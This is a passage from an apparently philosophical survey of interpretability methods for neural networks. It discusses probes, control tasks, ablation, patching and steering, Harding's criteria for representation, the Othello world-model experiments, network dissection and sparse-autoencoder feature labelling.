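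Ramsey's objection is therefore strong when a detector has one fixed effect, and much weaker when many computations combine the detector's activity with other information. In the second case, content explains a pattern of successes and errors that a list of causes doesn't. But the pattern doesn't settle whether that content is "dog" or "dog-shaped image".

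## Testing whether a network uses what a feature indicates

A dog feature is a better candidate for a representation if many later computations use its activity, and researchers can test whether they do. The usual first step is to train a probe to detect a condition from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the condition, but not that the network uses this information. The difference matters for Dretske's later theory, which requires a state to have its effects because of what it indicates.

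### What a successful probe shows

To probe a language model for parts of speech, researchers give it sentences, record its activations at each word and train a probe to predict from them whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. They then test the probe on new sentences. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a strong form of the assumption behind this method is that a model represents something if and only if probes can consistently predict it. In one influential argument of this kind, known as the pipeline hypothesis, researchers compared the accuracy of probes at different layers of BERT, a 2018 language model. They concluded that BERT recognises surface features first, then syntax and then meaning, the order in which older language software worked.

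If this assumption were true, pixels would represent dogs. Everything that InceptionV1 computes about a picture comes from the pixels, so a powerful enough classifier could find the dogs there too. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, similarly point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but discovering the topic without the key would take an enormous amount of work. They therefore measure usable information, which is the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. Linear probes, for example, only add up weighted activations. Choosing a family amounts to hypothesizing how the network stores the information.

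Even a simple probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the condition. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) discusses an experiment in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the language model LLaMA's activations. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negations of those statements, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth only in the original statements. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

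### Control tasks

A probe might also succeed by learning the task itself. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word "dog" from the activations can memorise that it is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes can do this. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "dog" received the tag for past-tense verbs, that was the right answer for "dog" in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

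Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its accuracy of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the probe to 10 hidden units made it much more selective and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

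Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. Hewitt and colleagues later tested this by giving the probe a basic encoding of each word and measuring how much usable information about parts of speech each layer added. The first layer added 0.22 bits and the second 0.20. The older method, which subtracts a baseline score from each layer's score, had given 0.20 and 0.16, so some of the apparent difference between the layers came from word identity.

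Control tasks rest on the assumption that random tags are unrelated to the network, so only the probe can learn them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probing method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which made it look less selective than competing methods, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The random tag depends on the word, and the activations usually encode which word it is, so high accuracy on the control task may be partly due to the network.

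Researchers still use the method. Barez and colleagues include it in their survey, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to a different problem. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into the model (a technique explained below). States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

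A control task can show that a probe's accuracy isn't due only to the probe's own ability to learn the task, but the network may still not use the information the probe decodes. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether it does.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The scene-describing network from section 6 has units for a dog (d), a lead (l), water (w) and sheep (s). Its output for "someone is walking a dog" is max(0, d + l − 1), which is 1 for a picture of a dog on a lead. Ablation removes a feature's activity, for example by setting it to zero. If we set d to 0, the output falls to 0, so the network needed the dog unit to produce this description.

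Patching replaces a feature's activity with its activity on a different input. Suppose the network is processing a picture of a cat on a lead, and we replace the dog unit's activity, d, with its value for a picture of a dog. The output rises from 0 to 1. So when there is a lead, changing the dog unit is enough to produce the description.

In steering, a researcher increases or decreases a feature's activity by a chosen amount. Researchers at Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge direction from section 3. When they fixed it at ten times its original value, the model's output mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified the model as the bridge. When they strengthened a direction for brain science, the model's answer to a question about which science is most interesting changed from physics to neuroscience.

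If ablating a feature makes no difference, the network may still have been using it. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Suppose a network has two equally active dog units, and its output is the larger of their activations. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both changes the output. Researchers can discover this by rerunning the network on the same picture with different units removed.

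### Harding's three criteria

A change in a network's output does not always show that the network was using information about a particular condition. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns each of three criteria that many philosophers accept into an experimental test. By these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a condition if it carries information about the condition, the system uses this information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the condition. Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

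One of her examples is a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb.

The test for information is whether researchers can train a successful probe. If L is the probe's average loss on new inputs, the mutual information between the condition Z and the activations h has a lower limit:

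I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

In the earlier example with 10,000 images, the uncertainty H about whether an image showed a dog was 0.286 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits would therefore show that the activations carry at least 0.186 bits of information about this.

The test for use is a careful ablation. It must make probes for the condition less certain while barely changing the readings of probes for other conditions, and the system's output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes these to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so this is no evidence that it was using the information.

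To test for misrepresentation, researchers change the activations so that probe readings move towards the true answer, again leaving other readings unchanged, and check whether the output improves. If BERT rejected the sentence because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, correcting the activations towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. Patching can't fully replace this test because it requires a second sentence that differs only in the relevant respect, and it assumes that the network represented that sentence correctly.

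Nobody knows exactly how later layers extract information from the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Ideally, an intervention should have the right effect on every successful probe that plausibly works the way the later layers do. In practice, researchers can train several such probes and treat them as a sample, so the evidence can be stronger or weaker.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and checks whether the members match in both pairs or in neither. Part of the computation tracks whether the members of a pair, such as two facial expressions, are the same, and the network needs this to give the right answer. When part of a network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural, according to the paper, to call this a misrepresentation, which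 may help explain the wrong answer.

We can also apply the correction test to the swimming fox that activated the dog unit in the scene-describing network. Setting d to 0 would remove both of the network's mistakes about the scene. But 0 is the correct value only if the unit's content is "dog". If the content is "dog or fox", the unit's activation was already correct. "Dog" explains the two mistakes better, but they count as mistakes only because we have already decided that the network's task is to report dogs. Harding deliberately stipulates the task, and acknowledges that her criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate.

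### Removing one condition without removing others

Testing for use requires removing information about one condition and leaving the rest. A popular method is iterative null-space projection. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates it with the example of whether a word is inside a relative clause, such as "that the dog chased". Researchers train a linear probe to detect this, then remove from the activations everything the probe relies on, so that it gives the same answer for every word. They train another probe on what remains and repeat until linear probes can no longer detect relative clauses. If the model then chooses the wrong verbs more often, it seems to have been using this information.

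Harding objects that the method may also remove information about other conditions. The pentagon from section 1 shows how this happens. Two numbers encode five conditions, and a later unit registers a condition if the reading along its direction is above 0.35. If we remove the direction for dogs, the activations also lose any part of the other four patterns that lay along that line. The two neighbouring conditions, when present, still give a reading of about 0.90 along their own directions. But for the two conditions further away, the reading falls from 1 to 0.345, just below the cutoff, so the network misses them. If it now makes more mistakes, we can't tell whether it had been using information about dogs or about one of these other conditions.

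Williams and colleagues write that the method fails to distinguish between "hypothesised and confounding" contents. Harding notes that some overlap is unavoidable when there are more conditions than numbers in the activations. The method also removes more than her test requires, because it reduces linear probes to chance accuracy, whereas an ablation only has to make their predictions less certain. Yet it can remove too little, since its inventors found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the information.

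Harding suggests changing the activations in small steps and penalizing any change in the output of a probe for another condition. Researchers can also remove the same number of random directions and compare the results. These precautions work only for conditions that researchers have thought to check. If two conditions cannot be separated, Harding thinks it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

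### Yetman's objections

Yetman's own account is close to Harding's. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He differs from Harding mainly on two points.

Yetman objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it also explains how they get between any two other points in the city. If a state represents the city only relative to one journey, that representation doesn't explain the others. This is a good objection when applied to language models, which perform many tasks. It matters less for InceptionV1, which has only one. Researchers can also use Harding's tests on several tasks,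 and a feature that passes on all of them will have the generality Yetman wants.

Yetman also thinks that misrepresentation isn't needed to diagnose representation. Harding makes it a criterion because correct representations are supposed to explain success and incorrect ones failure. But someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone with a map that is accurate only about highways will do well by staying on them. So success and failure depend on how the system uses a representation as well as on whether it is correct. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise finds the criterion redundant for its own purposes.

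These examples don't show that a representation could be incapable of error, since the highway map is wrong about most of the city. Harding requires only that error be possible in principle, and both of Yetman's maps meet that requirement. Yetman may be right that researchers can establish that something is a representation without testing for error. But they need to test for error to determine its content, because responding to a fox is an error if the content is "dog" but not if it is "dog or fox". Yetman doesn't need to choose between such contents because he leaves open what language models represent.

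### Information, usable information and use

Some disagreements of this kind may come from using "representation" for different things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the notions found in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels:

| A representation is a state that ... | Typical evidence | What this leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| carries information | It correlates with a condition | When is it wrong? Which of the correlated conditions is its content? |
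| carries usable information | A simple decoder can read the condition | Does the system itself use it? Who has described the system's task correctly? |
| is in use | Changing it changes what the system does | What exactly is its content? What about states that only become useful later? |

Someone wearing glasses that flip everything they see may reach to the left for a cup on the right. Their visual system still carries as much information as before, so the amount of information can't explain the mistake. A notion of representation that requires more than carrying information can help. For example, a brain area that responds to faces may also respond to electrical sockets. If we assume that the area is for recognising people, its response to a socket is an error, but that assumption comes from the researcher.

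Even evidence that a system uses a state doesn't always settle what the state represents. The frog's state from section 5 clearly triggers the frog's response to prey, for example, but philosophers still disagree about the state's content. Tests for use can also miss states that matter for learning. If someone memorises a phrase in a foreign language without understanding it, the memory has little effect on their behaviour until they learn the language.

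Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research. That seems right for most purposes, but a researcher who explains an output by what a feature represents needs evidence that the network uses what the feature indicates, which accurate probes alone do not provide.

### A network trained on Othello

The best-known attempt to test whether a network uses the information its features carry is a series of experiments on Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves such as "E3" or "D6", without giving it the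 rules or showing it a board.

The researchers trained one version of the network on about 140,000 games between human players, keeping back a fifth of them for testing, and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had just memorized games, they trained another version with one of the four possible opening moves excluded from the training games. On games that began with that move, its error rate was 0.02%.

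They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the error rates at the seventh of the network's eight layers:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Nonlinear | 26.2% | 11.4% | 1.7% |

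Goldstein and Levinstein describe how such a result could be misleading. The activations might contain only the list of moves so far, and a probe that had learned the rules of Othello could compute the board from that list. The untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, but the nonlinear probe got 26.2% of the tiles wrong there, so it evidently couldn't compute the board from just any record of the moves. Training must have put the information into a more usable form, though this doesn't show that the network used it.

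To test whether the network used the board state that the probe read from its activations, Li and colleagues edited that state. They chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read it as black. They had to repeat this in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves, which partly reversed the change. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions changed to fit the edited board, so the information affected the choice of moves. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this a stronger case for content than probing alone, on the grounds that correlations are easy to find. However, the method can't reveal contents that nobody has thought of, because each proposition needs its own probe.

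### "Mine" and "yours"

The poor results of the linear probes suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. But Neel Nanda and colleagues got good results from a linear probe on the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Their probe classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white.

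Some arithmetic shows why this helps. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. If it is black's turn as often as white's, m alone gives no information about colour. A linear probe for colour would therefore fail on a network that stores m and t in separate directions, even though m and t together determine the colour.

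"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one method to find legal moves whoever is about to play. Nanda and colleagues changed a tile from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed pattern to the activations in each layer, and the predicted moves again fitted the edited board. The label "black disc on E6" would be wrong for this direction, because it stands for a black disc when black is about to move and a white disc when white is.

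In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They used an unsupervised method to recover the board from the activations with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features. This is good evidence that different kinds of network reliably come to carry information about the board. But accuracy and similarity don't show what the networks do with that information.

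### The board or the legal moves

Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict moves, so perhaps its features represent which moves are legal and not the board itself. The edits count against this for most of the game, because changing a tile affects the legal moves in ways that depend on the other tiles. Suppose we change E4 from "yours" to "mine" in these positions, considering only the discs in row 4:

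| Row 4 before the change | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| D4 empty, E4 yours, F4 mine | D4 stops being a legal move |
| C4 empty, D4 yours, E4 yours, F4 mine | C4 remains a legal move |
| C4 empty, D4 yours, E4 yours, F4 empty | C4 becomes a legal move |

If the direction for E4 represents who owns the disc on that square, that single content explains all three results. We would expect changing the direction to have the same effect each time if it instead represented a particular move as legal. The dog unit's varied effects in the scene-describing network are the same kind of evidence.

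The board state that the network computes doesn't explain every prediction, however. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes its next move before it computes the board state. By then almost every empty tile is a legal move, so the network can predict legal moves well without computing who owns each disc. The activations may still carry information about the board in these positions, but there is no evidence that the network uses it for those predictions.

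A more modest interpretation is that the feature represents something about the moves rather than the board. The random games were only lists of moves, and in Othello the moves determine the position. Instead of "the disc on E4 is mine", the content could be "the moves so far are of the kind that leave E4 mine". These contents agree in every possible game, so no edit could distinguish them. The experiments support a content about individual tiles over one about legal moves, but they can't show that this content is about a board rather than the sequence of moves.

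Editing a correct activation shows that the network uses it, but not that any of the network's own mistakes come from misrepresentation. Harding's correction test could show this. The version trained on human games makes enough illegal predictions to study. For each one, researchers could find the tiles where the probe's reading differs from the actual board, edit the activations to match the board, and see whether the prediction becomes legal. If it doesn't, the mistake may lie in how the network uses its representation of the board. However, the nonlinear probe for this version misreads at least 9% of tiles even at its best layer, so some apparent misrepresentations would be errors in the probe.

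### What interventions leave open

Intervening on a feature can rule out contents that would have different effects on later layers. It can't distinguish "dog" from "dog-shaped image" if later layers would do the same thing in either case. Setting the dog unit to 1 makes the network describe a dog, but later layers receive only the number 1, regardless of what produced it. A theory that bases content on selection history could distinguish the two, but it would rely on facts about training that the intervention doesn't reveal.

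Interventions can also put a network into states that it would never reach by itself. In the scene-describing network, d is always 0 or 1. Suppose that a researcher steers it to 10 while the network processes a picture with no lead and no water. The outputs for "someone is walking a dog" and "a dog is swimming" are then both max(0, 10 + 0 − 1) = 9. This doesn't show that the unit represents dogs being walked or swimming, because it produces these descriptions only when its value is far outside the normal range. On ordinary pictures, it can't produce either one without a lead or water.

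Harding warns that such effects can get worse with each layer the altered activations pass through. The Othello edits carry some of the same risk, since changing a single disc may produce a position that no sequence of legal moves could reach. Patching is safer in that the replacement activity comes from a real input, but combining it with the other activations may still produce a pattern the network has never processed. Researchers can reduce the risk by making the smallest change that works and checking its effect on the next layer as well as on the final output. They can also compare its effects with those of random changes of the same size.

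If steering along a direction changes a model's answers at ten times the usual strength but has no effect at strengths that occur on ordinary inputs, the experiment shows how later layers respond to a stronger signal than they normally receive. Steering within the normal range better tests whether the model uses the direction, although a backup mechanism could hide the effect.

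## How features are named and how well the names hold

A large network can have millions of features, and researchers need some idea of what a feature responds to before they can test what it does. They usually look at the inputs that activate it, so most labels begin as claims about what a feature indicates. Labeling methods differ in which inputs they use and how they choose the wording, and these choices can change the label even if the feature stays the same.

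### Matching units to marked regions

Network dissection, the method from section 3, scores a unit against a concept by dividing the overlap between the unit's active region and the region marked for that concept by the total area the two regions cover. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored units in image classifiers against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Each unit had a separate activation for each part of a picture, and they counted it as active only at the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest. They labelled each unit with its highest-scoring concept if that score passed 0.04.

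The score measures indication, and it penalises both false alarms and misses. We can apply it to the unit from section 2 by counting pictures instead of areas. The unit fired on 450 of 500 dogs, 60 of 100 foxes and 94 other pictures. Its score is therefore 450/654 (0.69) for "dog", 510/694 (0.73) for "dog or fox" and 60/644 (0.09) for "fox". It would pass as a detector for all three. "Dog or fox" scores highest, but the unit would get the label "dog" because the list of concepts doesn't include disjunctions. Leaving them out avoids the disjunction problem, but it is no reason to think that the unit's content is "dog".

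The score also depends on how much of the total image area a concept covers. A unit that is active over 0.5% of that area can't score above 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5%. If sky covered a seventh of the area, a unit that responded only to sky would score below 0.04 and would not count as a sky detector.

Freiesleben adds that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, even with such a low threshold. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold affected the number of detectors but not which networks had more. This result supports their comparisons between networks, but not the label on any particular unit.

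They also asked people whether each label described most of the 15 image patches that activated its unit most strongly. For units that people could interpret in the last of five layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the list had too few words for simple shapes and textures. Sometimes the two kinds of label differed though neither was obviously wrong. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines". Räz compares the method to choosing the best explanation from a bad lot, where even the best one may be false.

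Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. These directions carry the same information as the units, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So the labels reflected something about the units themselves, not just the information in the layer.

### Looking at the strongest examples

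A researcher can also name a feature without a list, by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. This method relies on the probability of a condition given strong activity and ignores cases where the condition holds but the feature is inactive. If the ten strongest examples all show greyhounds, the names "greyhound", "dog" and "thin animal" fit them equally well.

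Ten curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1 have the most varied evidence for their label of any units. Each responds to curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the label. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) then studied the units in detail, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) examined the weights that produce their responses.

| Test | Result | Evidence about |
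|---|---|---|
| Adjust an image to activate the unit as much as possible | The result is always a curve, even when the procedure favours variety | Causes of activity |
| Look at photographs from different activation levels | Strong activations go with clear curves at the right angle, moderate ones with flawed curves | Indication |
| Sort over 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations | The groups mostly fall at different activation levels | Indication |
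| Draw artificial curves, lines and corners | Curves activate the unit whatever their colour or brightness; lines and corners do so only weakly | Causes of activity |
| Rotate photographs | As one unit becomes inactive, the unit for the next angle becomes active | Causes of activity |
| Read the incoming weights | Earlier units for lines and simpler curves excite the unit when they are active along a curve | How the response arises |
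| Read the outgoing weights | Later units for circles and spirals take input from it | Use |
| Build a similar network by hand | Its units respond much like the trained ones | Whether the explanation of the weights is adequate |

Some drawings of plain curves activated one of these units up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did, which rules out that it is a clock detector. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activated it most might have called it one, because many of them were of clocks. The drawings are the kind of test that section 3 described for a child learning the concept of water.

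The hand-sorting is harder to interpret. The unit was active for some photographs in which Cammarata had found no curve. The researchers traced the activity back through the weights, found faint curves in many of these photographs, and concluded that the unit had detected curves he had missed. That may be right, but the tracing relies on similar labels for earlier units. The artificial images are better evidence, because the researchers knew what they had drawn.

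These tests do not settle whether to name a unit after a nearer cause of its activity or a more distant one. One unit in the next layer seemed to respond to upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at other angles, but turned out to respond to the rims of cups and pans. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but admit that such labels involve a judgement about whether the unit tracks shapes or objects.

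### Strong and weak activations

The curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely was active in only 11% of cases, and nearly always weakly. Curves were much less common among the weak activations than among the strong ones. Clear and flawed curves together accounted for 55% of the detector's total activation.

An invented example shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 inputs. On 100 of them its activation is 10, and 95 of these show dogs. On the other 9,900 its activation is 0.5, and 1,980 of these show dogs while the rest show other furry animals.

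| How we count | Share that are dogs | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong activations | 95% | "dog" |
| Every activation equally | 21% | "furry animal" |
| In proportion to strength | 33% | "furry animal, especially a dog" |

All three counts are accurate. Which one matters for content depends on what later layers do with the feature. If they respond only to activations above 5, weaker ones don't affect them, and "dog" describes what they receive. If they add up its activity over a whole picture, many weak activations can matter more than a few strong ones. Weak activity can also be a side effect of superposition, like the readings below the next layer's cutoff in the pentagon example from section 1.

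A researcher who labels a feature from its strongest examples therefore assumes that the weak ones don't count. Like the appeal to normal conditions in section 4, this assumption needs a better justification than the neat label it produces.

Several recent methods use examples from the whole range of activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes a label receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether a label predicts the strength of the response. A language model reads the label and 50 documents, then guesses each document's activation band. The score is the correlation between the guessed and actual order.

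A feature's strongest examples also depend on the collection of text searched. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that Bolukbasi and colleagues, working on BERT in 2021, found that explanations change with the data used to find the strongest examples. They called this an interpretability illusion, because a unit could seem to stand for one simple concept when it encoded something more complicated. Suppose a feature is active for both dates and quantities. Its ten strongest examples might all be dates in a collection of newspapers and all be quantities in a collection of recipes. Either label would look convincing to someone who used only one collection. This is an example of the reference class problem from section 2.

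### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In language models, researchers usually label directions found by a sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let x be the list of activations in one layer. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list z, often 16 to 64 times as long, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

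z = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises activity in the features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero.

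The pentagon gives a small example, with two units and five directions. Suppose the autoencoder subtracts 0.31 from each reading (the reading along neighbouring directions when one condition is present at strength 1), replaces negative results with zero and divides by 0.69. When one condition is present at strength 1, it gets 1 for the right feature and 0 for the others, and can rebuild both units' activations exactly. But when two conditions that aren't neighbours are both present at strength 1, it gets 0.45 for the feature between them and 0 for the rest. The two units' activations are the same as when the middle condition is present alone at a lower strength, so the autoencoder can't distinguish the two cases.

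Each feature has two sets of weights. Its row in A determines when it is active, and researchers steer with it by adding its column in D. Labels based on activating inputs describe only the row in A. The loss doesn't require features to correspond to directions that the network itself uses.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well autoencoders recover known directions. They generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred much more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. These percentages may not apply to real networks, where nobody knows how many directions there are, but they show that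 rebuilding activations well is weak evidence of having found the right directions.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The most famous feature of this kind is the Golden Gate Bridge direction from sections 3 and 7. Researchers at Anthropic found it by training autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature, from the largest autoencoder, was active for passages about the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian. It was also active for photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

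The different languages count against the label "the words 'Golden Gate'", since the Japanese and Greek passages may not contain those words, and the photographs count against any label that mentions only words. These varied inputs are much better evidence than a list of strong examples from one kind of text, because they have almost nothing in common except the bridge. To exclude "landmark in San Francisco" or "red suspension bridge", researchers need texts about the city's other landmarks and about red bridges elsewhere. The researchers had a language model rate how well passages at different activation levels fitted the label, and the passages with the strongest activations nearly always fitted it well. Such ratings measure how often the bridge is present when the feature is active, but not how often the feature fails to respond when the bridge is present.

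### Labels written by language models

Nobody can label millions of features by hand. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic method that OpenAI introduced in 2023. One language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes a label for it. A second model, given only that label and other texts, predicts the feature's activation at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

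Two tests that need less compute are now more common. In detection, a model uses the label to predict whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model classifies the marked tokens as fitting the label or not. All three tests measure whether a label helps predict the feature's activity, which is indication in a weak statistical sense.

The first labels did badly in tests. Huang and colleagues (2023) evaluated GPT-4's labels for units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, by checking whether each unit was active for all the texts its label covered and no others, and whether changing the unit affected the model as the label would suggest. Even labels with high scores had high error rates and almost no causal support. Chen later found that, across 400 units from the same release, predictions based on the labels had an average correlation of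 only 0.160 with the actual activations. A rule that used only the order of the texts in the file reached 0.227, because the file listed the most activating texts first.

Scores in 2026 look much better. Korznikov and colleagues tested labels for 200 features of a standard autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's smaller language models. A language model used each label to sort 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 that didn't, and was right 90% of the time on average. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time, which is some evidence that a language model can stand in for a human judge.

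A label can fit poorly even when accuracy is 90%, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 texts and the judge is right about 90% of both the active and the inactive texts. In 100,000 texts, the judge will pick out 90 of the 100 active ones and also 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of the texts it picks out will activate the feature. A label like "animals" could therefore do well in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts even if the feature responded only to dogs.

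If researchers choose the inactive texts at random, most will have nothing to do with animals, so the names "animals" and "dogs" will do about equally well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. For a dog feature, these might be texts about foxes or wolves, which are the inputs the disjunction problem is about.

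Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence for a label similarly in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They consider selected activating examples weak evidence and correct predictions on new texts moderate evidence. The strongest evidence comes from counterexamples and difficult texts that don't activate the feature, if the label also distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

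### Scoring well without reading the label

Chen asked whether a score could be high for reasons unrelated to the label. He examined fuzzing tests of features in GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. In texts that activated a feature, the test marked the most active tokens, 1.9 on average. In the other texts it usually marked more tokens, 3.6 on average, and chose them at random. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive texts, was therefore right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive texts. Language models given the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

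The language models may not have used this clue. When Chen removed it and tested one of them, that model's average score stayed about the same. But a score of 0.84 is poor evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score higher on the same test.

A fairer test compares each label with labels taken from other features. Chen cut texts at random points, so that a token's position gave no clue to the activation, and had a model predict the activations of 49 features. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. So the labels contain information about when the features are active, though a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activity. Chen doesn't conclude that published comparisons between labelling methods are wrong, because the same clues may raise all the scores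 by similar amounts.

### Features of untrained networks

As a more drastic control, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. As a check, they gave the trained model a new random input vector every time a token occurred, which removed any stable connection between words and activations, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

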